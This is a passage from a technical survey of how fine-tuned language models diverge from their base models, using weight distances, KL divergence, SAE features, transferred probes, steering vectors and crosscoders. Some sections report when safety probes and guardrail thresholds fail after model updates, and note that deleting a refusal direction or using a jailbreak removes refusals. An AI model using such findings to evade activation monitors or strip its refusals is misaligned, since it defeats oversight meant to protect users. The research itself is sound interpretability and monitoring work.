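$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

Here U, Σ and V come from W itself, the matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Each of these numbers changes a large part of the matrix, so the update could be dense when measured by the share of weights changed, even though it is one of the smallest ever made by number of trained parameters.

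Weights can also move far while behavior hardly changes. In the extreme case, shuffling a layer's hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. A more natural case is late pretraining. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) followed the open Pythia models through 10,000 late training steps. The squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the divergence between outputs grew with about the 0.2 power of that number. Ten times as many steps thus meant about ten times the squared weight distance but only about 1.6 times the divergence.

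### Activations and the features read from them

Activations are closer to what interpretability researchers study. For one token, let $h^0$ and $h^1$ be the activation vectors of the base model and the derivative at the same layer. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(h^0, h^1) = \frac{h^0 \cdot h^1}{\lVert h^0\rVert \, \lVert h^1\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

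Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares whole sets of activations. Put the base model's activations for many inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the derivative's in Y, and subtract the average from each column. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high if inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. It stays at 1 if fine-tuning rotates the entire activation space. A probe trained on the base model would then read the wrong direction, although a newly trained probe would be as accurate as before. High CKA is therefore better evidence that the information survives than that an old tool still works.

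A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations into more interpretable parts. It learns a dictionary of many thousands of features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers can run the base and derivative models' activations through an SAE trained on the base model, then compare the two resulting lists of feature strengths, called codes, by cosine similarity.

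Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this for four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B. The starting point was Google's instruction-tuned version, so the experiment covers fine-tuning of a chat model. These are the similarities in layer 22 of 26 at the end of training:

| Fine-tuned on | Cosine of activations | Cosine of SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
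| mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| calling tools, 50 examples | 0.976 | 0.873 |

In layer 7, the SAE codes stayed much more similar, at 0.87 to 0.95. The tool-calling model changed more than the refusal model when measured by activations, but much less when measured by SAE codes.

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 are less similar than they may seem. They are 16 degrees apart, and if they have equal length, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. The cosine can also be this high when the informative part of an activation has changed completely. Suppose that all activations share a large constant component, and that a token's activation is (10, 2, 0) in the base model and (10, 0, 2) after fine-tuning. The cosine is 100/104, or 0.96. An SAE that subtracts the constant component is left with (2, 0) and (0,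 2), which have a cosine of 0.

The drop in Chopra's codes does not necessarily mean that the model's concepts changed this much. An SAE sets a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so small shifts can switch many weak features on or off. The SAE may also fit the fine-tuned model less well. A useful check would be to add random changes of the same size to the original activations and see how much the codes drop.

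### Divergence between outputs

The usual measure for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives each possible next token y the probability $p_0(y)$ and the derivative gives it $p_1(y)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_1) = \sum_y p_0(y) \log_2 \frac{p_0(y)}{p_1(y)}$$

Researchers average the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over many texts. It is 0 for identical predictions and has no upper limit. Its value depends on the order of the models. If the base model gives two words 50% each and the derivative gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.74 bits with the base model first (the forward KL) and 0.53 bits with the derivative first.

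To give such numbers a scale, Kishino and colleagues estimated the KL divergence for many pairs of models from the probabilities each model assigned to 10,000 texts.

| Pair of models | KL divergence, bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| same training with a different random seed (Pythia 410M) | about 0.1 |
| base model and fine-tune | 0.40 |
| original and 8-bit copy | 0.44 |
| original and 4-bit copy | 0.49 |
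| random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
| random pair of any type | 2.2 |

All values except the first are medians. Fine-tunes are closer to their base than to most other models of the same type, as one would hope. An 8-bit copy is about as far from its original as a fine-tune is, even though compression isn't meant to teach the model anything. The distance measures how much the predictions shifted on general text, and a slight shift on every text can add up to as much as a large shift on a few.

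Averages can also hide important changes. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly reranks tokens that the base model already favored, at a small number of positions where it was uncertain. The average divergence over all tokens may then be small, even if these changes turn many wrong answers into right ones. Benchmark accuracy can hide even more. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a fine-tune of Llama 2 chat 7B that scored 52.0% on a test where the original scored 54.1%, although the two models gave different answers to 32.8% of the questions.

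Similar outputs do not guarantee similar internals. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) applies this to distillation, where a student may match its teacher's outputs closely and still learn quite different representations. A fine-tune starts from its base's representations, so it probably stays much closer to them than in this worst case, but a small KL divergence alone doesn't establish that.

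### Why a distance needs a baseline

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because of random choices such as the order of the examples. The distance between a base model and its fine-tune includes this random variation. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this variation in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

They took an SAE trained on the base model and recorded which features in one layer tended to be active together with which features in a later layer, on 500 pieces of general text. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the sets of pairs for two models, the distance between them is

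$$D = 1 - \frac{|E_0 \cap E_1|}{|E_0 \cup E_1|}$$

They then compared the distance from the base model to its fine-tuned version with the distances between reruns. The table includes GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs farther from the base than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
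| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

In Qwen3-1.7B, SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs, and two SFT runs differed from each other in about 180, which implies that roughly 70% of the changes in one run also occurred in the other. A researcher with a single fine-tune can't tell which of its changes another run would share. For GRPO, about half the changes were shared, which could be chance, because pairs near the cutoff easily drop out in any run. GRPO still improved the model at its task, so a model can learn something without moving detectably by this measure.

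The number of reruns limits how strong the evidence can be, just as the number of shuffled copies does in the test for a common origin. If training changes the model no more than a rerun does, the base is like one more run, so k reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), no matter how large the distance is. With four reruns, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were outside the range of the reruns.

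The researchers do not interpret the distance as evidence that the mechanism changed. In a separate experiment, they disrupted the features involved in the changed pairs. The features specific to the SFT model affected its output, but in two of three settings, their effect relative to that of the base model's own features was smaller in the SFT model than in the base model. The third setting failed a validity check.

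For most public derivatives this kind of baseline isn't available, because the uploader normally publishes one run and too little detail to repeat it.

The measuring tool can also cause apparent drift. Some researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, starting each time from the previous SAE, and track how its features move. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, tests this method by retraining the SAE in the same way on an unchanging base model, so any movement must come from the retraining. For one type of SAE at layer 18, the release reports a figure of 95.1%, or 91.3% after a correction for frozen features. This is most likely the share of the apparent drift that retraining alone reproduces, which would leave less than a tenth for the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned checkpoints all come from the same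 few training runs, so the exact share may not hold elsewhere.

Chopra and Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping one SAE fixed, but a fixed SAE matches the model less and less as the model changes. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, compared keeping the SAE fixed with training it further, using models that they trained for five generations on their own output. They also gave a second copy of each model the same amount of further training on real text, to isolate the effect of the synthetic data. Fixed SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately with each generation, and training the SAEs further mostly corrected this. But in the smaller model, Pythia-160M, information that had been concentrated in a few features became spread over many, and it stayed that way even after the SAEs were trained further. An SAE may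 therefore reconstruct a derivative's activations well but have less useful features.

### Predicting what a derivative will lose or gain

A distance is most useful if it predicts how the derivative will behave. Shenfeld and colleagues tested which measures predict forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. They trained a small image classifier on two tasks, fine-tuned it on one in many ways, and checked its accuracy on the other. R² is the share of variation in forgetting that a measure accounts for.

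| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
| activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| weight change, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |

In language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71. KL divergence would be a very convenient measure, since computing it takes only the two models and examples of the new task, but the result may not hold generally. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on a set of biomedical questions. Those correlations are very uncertain because each comparison had only six fine-tunes, so they weaken the case for KL divergence but don't refute it.

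KL divergence can only be measured once the derivative exists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to predict the effects of SFT from the original model and the training data alone. Their SAE-based transferability score relies on the idea that worked examples in a prompt change a model's activations in much the same way as training on them. It has three steps:

1. Give the original model questions from the fine-tuning data, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Select the 100 SAE features whose activity changes most, and call this set S.
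2. Give it questions x from another subject, with and without worked examples C from that subject.
3. Add up how much the features in S change:

$$\text{STS} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{j \in S} \big(h_j(C, x) - h_j(x)\big)^2$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of feature j. A high score means that the subject depends on features that fine-tuning is likely to alter, so performance on it should change more.

Predicting which features will change most works fairly well. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 features that changed most were among the 100 predicted. They then fine-tuned three models on the same problems. For each model, the correlation between the scores and the changes in performance across the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was above 0.7.

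That is promising for a method that needs no training, but MMLU-Pro has only 14 subjects. With 14 data points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. The score predicts only how much performance on a subject will change, which is much less specific than predicting a new behavior. It also requires the fine-tuning data, so a developer can use it before training a model, but an outsider usually can't use it on a model someone else has uploaded.

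## Whether interpretability tools built on a base model work on its descendants

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for one layer of one model can take a billion tokens of text, and training a probe takes labeled examples. Nobody will do this for each of the more than 170,000 models built on Qwen, so researchers would like to train these tools once on a base model and reuse them on its descendants. Reusing a tool requires less similarity between two models than sharing a circuit does. A probe only needs the information it reads to stay roughly where it was in the base model, even if later layers use that information differently.

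### Replacing a layer with its reconstruction

The usual check on an SAE is the splice test:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record its loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.
2. Run it again, but replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them.
3. Run it a third time with that layer's activations set to zero, which ruins the predictions.

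The share of the loss that the SAE recovers is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues spliced SAEs trained on base models into the matching chat models. In the Mistral-7B chat model, the base SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss, and an SAE trained on the chat model itself recovered 99.01% (reported in Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

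These percentages make both SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing a layer raises the loss so much. The chat model's loss was 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the layer zeroed, so recovering 98.85% still leaves the loss about 0.10 too high. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token about 10% less probability than before. With the chat model's own SAE, the loss is about 0.09 too high, so nearly all of the damage comes from using an SAE at all and very little from moving it between models.

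Kissane and colleagues excluded unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the first token of a text, because the SAEs failed on them. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed this, whereas training an SAE from scratch took 800 million. The base SAE also reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly for Gemma v1 2B. That chat model's weights are unusually far from its base model's, so in this case a simple measure of weight distance would have helped predict the problem.

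Whether an SAE transfers also depends on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applied the splice test to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The base SAE worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as an SAE trained there, except at the deepest layer tested, where their results clearly differed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found, for one pruning method, that SAEs can still work after many of a model's weights are removed.

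Developers can avoid the problem for their own chat models by building tools for them. Google DeepMind (2025) released interpretability tools for both the base and chat versions of its Gemma 3 models. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a page on Hugging Face, lists SAEs for every layer of both versions at five model sizes. Someone studying another developer's fine-tune of a Gemma chat model can start from the chat SAE, which is one training stage closer to the fine-tune than the base SAE is.

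### The same features, active at different times

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each pair. The SAEs have 65,536 features, with at most 100 active on any token. The researchers measured the share of activation variance that the reconstruction misses, changing the text and the model one at a time.

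Switching the base model's input from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. Most of the loss therefore comes from unfamiliar text, and training the base SAE partly on conversations would probably remove much of it. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

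Galichin and colleagues then compared which features were active in the two models. They ran both on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. But the overlap in active features (those active in both models divided by those active in either) was only 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between 18 and 67. The researchers call this feature drift. In their account, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and adds few new ones.

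The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tokens were selected for being different in the two models. As in Chopra's comparison, small shifts in weak features may also explain part of the result.

Their case study on refusal is more convincing because it tests what the features do. Using the base SAE for layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, they made separate lists for the base and chat models of the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction from each list and used each rebuilt direction to intervene on that model.

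| Features selected in | Cosine with the true refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after deleting the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| the base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without intervention, all responses to the harmful requests were safe. The base model's dictionary contained the features needed to control refusal in the chat model, but researchers could find them only by running the chat model. Some of the difference may come from format, because the chat model received the requests inside its chat template and the base model received them as plain text.

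### Why a good reconstruction can hide a changed meaning

A feature's label can become wrong after fine-tuning even if the splice score stays the same. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, but the splice score depends only on how accurately the weighted sum of feature directions reconstructs the model's activations. Suppose a feature is active in the base model when a text mentions weapons, and after fine-tuning it is active when a user asks for something the model should refuse. The SAE would reconstruct the activations equally well in both models, but the label "weapons" would be wrong in the fine-tuned model.

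Researchers can use a fixed SAE to describe what fine-tuning changed. Chopra argues that a change in the SAE's output must reflect a real shift in the model, since the SAE stayed the same. That is right about feature activity, but describing the shift in terms of concepts also requires the old feature labels to still be correct. For a few important features, the labels are fairly easy to check by reading the texts that activate each feature most in the derivative.

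The splice score is also an average over all tokens. If a fine-tuned model uses a direction missing from the dictionary on one token in a thousand, the score will hardly change, even if that token determines whether the model helps with a dangerous request.

### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

A probe is easier to evaluate than an SAE because the test examples have labels. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The other was a distilled model that the company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

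The probe's training data came from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that use the same alarming words (for example, "How can I kill a Python process?"). For each prompt, the probe's input was the average activation over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompts it had not been trained on.

He also computed a safety direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on safe prompts from its average on unsafe ones. He then measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's. The table shows this angle and the AUC of each probe, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

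| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | AUC of base probe on successor | AUC of successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
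| | instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Heavy fine-tuning rotated the safety direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but the transferred probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is strong evidence that a probe can still work after such training. Models trained only with reinforcement learning were too easy a test because their activations barely differed from the base model's. In a preliminary run, the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.9998, and AUC changed by at most 0.002.

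The change in AUC understates how much performance is lost by reusing a probe, because safe and unsafe prompts are easier to separate in the successors. A probe trained on the successor beat the transferred probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

### What a 30-degree rotation does to a probe

A simple model shows how much separation a rotation should cost. Suppose that the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds in activation space, each with spread σ in every direction, and that their centers are a distance m apart. A probe that reads along the line between the centers gets a separation of

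$$d' = \frac{m}{\sigma}$$

If a probe's direction is off by an angle $\theta$, the centers are only $m\cos\theta$ apart along that direction, while the spread stays the same. The probe therefore keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation, which is 0.87 at 30 degrees.

The effect on AUC is smaller still. The distilled Llama model's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying that d′ by cos 35.1° (0.82) gives 1.71, or an AUC of 0.886, and the measured AUC was 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the separation, compared with the 82–86% predicted from the angles.

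The instruction-tuned models fit this pattern less well. The probe for Qwen2.5-14B kept 88% of the separation, but the rotation formula predicts 95% for a rotation of 17 degrees. All of these percentages have wide error margins, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

The geometry also explains how a direction can rotate without the old probe getting any worse. Suppose the centers are 2 apart along the probe's direction and σ is 1, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Fine-tuning then moves the centers 1.15 apart in a new, perpendicular direction. The line between them turns by 30 degrees, but the old probe still has an AUC of 0.92 because it does not measure movement in the new direction. A new probe that used both directions would reach 0.95. Tsatsos's results look a lot like this, with a stable old probe and a somewhat better new one.

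He also measured the rotation of 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A large angle therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning affected safety in particular, and in these experiments it did not predict how well the probe would work.

### What the harmfulness probes respond to

A probe for harmful requests might only be detecting certain words. On XSTest, a classifier given only the text of the prompts had an AUC of 0.728, well below every probe. Tsatsos then tested the same probes on OR-Bench, a second set of 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful. The probes still transferred, with AUC changes of −0.015 to +0.053, but the base probes scored only 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier, and the margin for Llama was just 0.03.

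At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The probes that transferred were therefore partly detecting prompts that sound harmful. The increase also points to a problem that AUC cannot detect, because a filter needs a cutoff and AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version in 18 comparisons. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in the cases where the threshold failed. If benign scores are normally distributed, shifting all the scores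 by about 1.3 standard deviations is enough to produce the worst-case increase. Rescoring a stored set of benign prompts on the new model and resetting the threshold brought the rate back to its target without any new labels.

### Probes that fail after small fine-tunes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reports much less favorable results. He trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the probes after the models had undergone small adapter fine-tunes or quantization. He counted an AUC drop of 0.05 or more as a failure. Probes failed in 43–54% of the tests on fine-tuned models, compared with 1–3% on quantized ones.

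The failure rate depended heavily on what the probe detects. Across all updates, it was 57% for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. These figures include quantized models, where failures were rare. Among fine-tuned models alone, Duan's totals imply that the personal-information probe failed in more than 80% of tests and the XSTest probe in at most 12%. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information, but this can explain only part of the gap.

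The XSTest result resolves most of the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos, who both used those prompts. Much of the remaining difference may come from the choice of layer. Duan tested six fixed layers, including early ones, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer where the two classes were easiest to separate. The size of the fine-tune doesn't explain the difference, since DeepSeek's distillation was far larger than Duan's adapters. A good result for one kind of probe is therefore weak evidence for another, even on the same derivative.

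In most failures, the information was still there. Probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the old and new models on the same unlabeled texts.
2. Fit a map A that turns the new model's activations into the old model's as closely as possible.
3. Apply the old probe to $A\,h^1$, where $h^1$ is the new model's activation.

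This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but the standard was fairly lenient. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC to 0.70. The repair does not reliably fix the threshold. When Shire and Kim fitted such a map with ridge regression, a standard linear method, the share of benign prompts flagged was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

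### Steering a derivative with a vector from its base

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, so it tests whether a direction still has the same effect as well as whether it still carries information. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested probing and steering on Llama-3.1-8B. The base model's probe for whether a statement is true was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate on the instruction-tuned model than that model's own probe. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction also switched the instruction-tuned model's answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as using the tuned model's own direction.

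The base model's refusal direction failed to transfer to the instruction-tuned model, which refused 98% of harmful requests. Deleting the tuned model's own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but deleting the base model's direction only lowered it to 95%. Adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, whereas adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. The version with supervised fine-tuning alone was in between. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but deleting that direction didn't change how often it refused harmful ones.

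Steering vectors for mathematics transfer better, though unevenly. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning when added at every layer. Vectors from the base model gave instruction-tuned models 55% to 94% of the improvement they got from their own vectors, and gave versions specialized in mathematics 32% to 36%. The only transfer that made a model worse was from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-tuned version.

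### What a working probe leaves open about behavior

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used probes trained on base models to read information that the tuned models refuse to give. They asked the base versions of two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B for numbers such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of drug abuse in an occupation. They trained the probes to predict these answers from the base models' activations on a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation. They then applied the probes to the chat models and compared the predictions with the answers the chat models gave after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

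Probes trained on the base models did about as well as probes trained on the chat models for countries and many attributes of occupations, but often did much worse for political figures and invented names. In many of those cases the chat model's probe also did poorly, so there may have been little consistent information to read.

Where transfer worked, the probe recovered an answer that the chat model would normally decline to state, but the probe alone could not show whether the model refuses the question. Probes for harmful requests have the same limitation. Tsatsos's labels mark which prompts a well-behaved model should refuse, and he did not measure whether any of the models refused them. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the base probe recognized unsafe prompts with an AUC of 0.925, yet Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned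 model's refusals.

A probe can also keep working when training targets the behavior itself. The XSTest probe stayed comparatively stable when Duan fine-tuned models on refusal and safety data. If a developer trained a model to comply with harmful requests, the base probe might well keep flagging those requests while the model answered them. So to learn whether a derivative still refuses, an auditor has to send it harmful requests and read the responses.

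## Which features chat training adds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model can describe a chat model only with the features it learned from the base model. If chat training created a new feature, that SAE would miss it or spread it across several old ones. To find new features, researchers train a single dictionary of features on both models and look for those that appear only in the chat model.

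This is a form of model diffing, the study of what changed between two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, which described it in 2018. They compare it to software review, where people read the changes since the last version instead of the whole program. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the changes from fine-tuning to be limited and easier to understand than a full model, because fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pretraining. Anthropic has used model diffing to track how a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came to recognize evaluations during training, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026). Their paper, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extends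 the method to models with different architectures.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced a tool for this called the crosscoder. It processes each token in three steps:

1. Run the base model and the chat model on the same text, and take both activation vectors at the same layer.
2. Turn the two vectors into a single list of feature strengths, most of which are zero.
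3. Rebuild each model's activation from that list, using a separate set of decoder vectors for each model.

The strength of feature j on text x is

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

where the vectors $e_j$ and the constant $b_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The two reconstructions are

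$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature has one strength per token but two decoder vectors. If a concept exists only in the chat model, the feature for it can't help rebuild the base model's activation, and training should shrink its base vector toward zero. The relative norm difference compares the lengths of the two vectors:

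$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. If a feature's chat vector has length 2.0 and its base vector has length 0.1, Δ is ½(1 + 1.9/2.0), or 0.975, so the feature counts as chat-only. If the two vectors are equally long, Δ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. At the chat-only cutoff of 0.9, the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector.

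Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with four to five thousand features in each model-specific group. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models. Taken at face value, chat training added about half a percent of the features. However, most of the model-specific features had no obvious interpretation, which was a reason to doubt that they were real.

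### Why many chat-only features are false

A crosscoder's training balances accurate reconstruction against a sparsity penalty, which keeps most feature strengths at zero. The original version uses an L1 penalty:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

where μ sets its weight. Adding the two lengths encourages features to specialize in one model. In the example above, the lengths add up to 2.1, and shrinking the base vector to zero saves 0.1. If the penalty treated the two vectors as one long vector, its length would be $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 0.1^2}$, or 2.0025, and the same change would save only 0.0025.

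Minder and colleagues show that this pressure can produce chat-only features for concepts that both models have. They call one cause complete shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, removing the base vector may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there.

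The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features. If a concept has strength 3 in both models and each decoder vector has length 1, a shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the L1 penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature add 3 × 1 each, also 6, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The L1 penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature.

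Decoupling can save space in the dictionary. If both models use a concept on some texts and each uses it alone on others, an accurate description needs three features: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. Two features, one for each model, can achieve the same loss, but the one labeled chat-only will also be active on texts where both models use the concept.

### Checking a feature with latent scaling

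Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. It takes the feature's chat vector and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

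The same fit to the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio of the two,

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

is near 0 for a genuine chat-only feature and near 1 for a shared one. In a simplified case, suppose that a feature is active on 100 tokens, that the chat model has the concept on all of them, and that the base model has it at the same strength on 60. The ratio is then 0.6.

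Fitting a feature separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows why the feature was wrongly attributed to chat training. With complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction error. With latent decoupling, other features supply the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction.

A different training rule, BatchTopK, avoids most of these errors. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing every active feature. Without a penalty pushing short base vectors toward zero, complete shrinkage is less likely. The fixed number also discourages decoupling, because a chat-only and a base-only feature use two of the kept activations where a shared feature would use one.

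Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, at layer 13 of 26. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a feature counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

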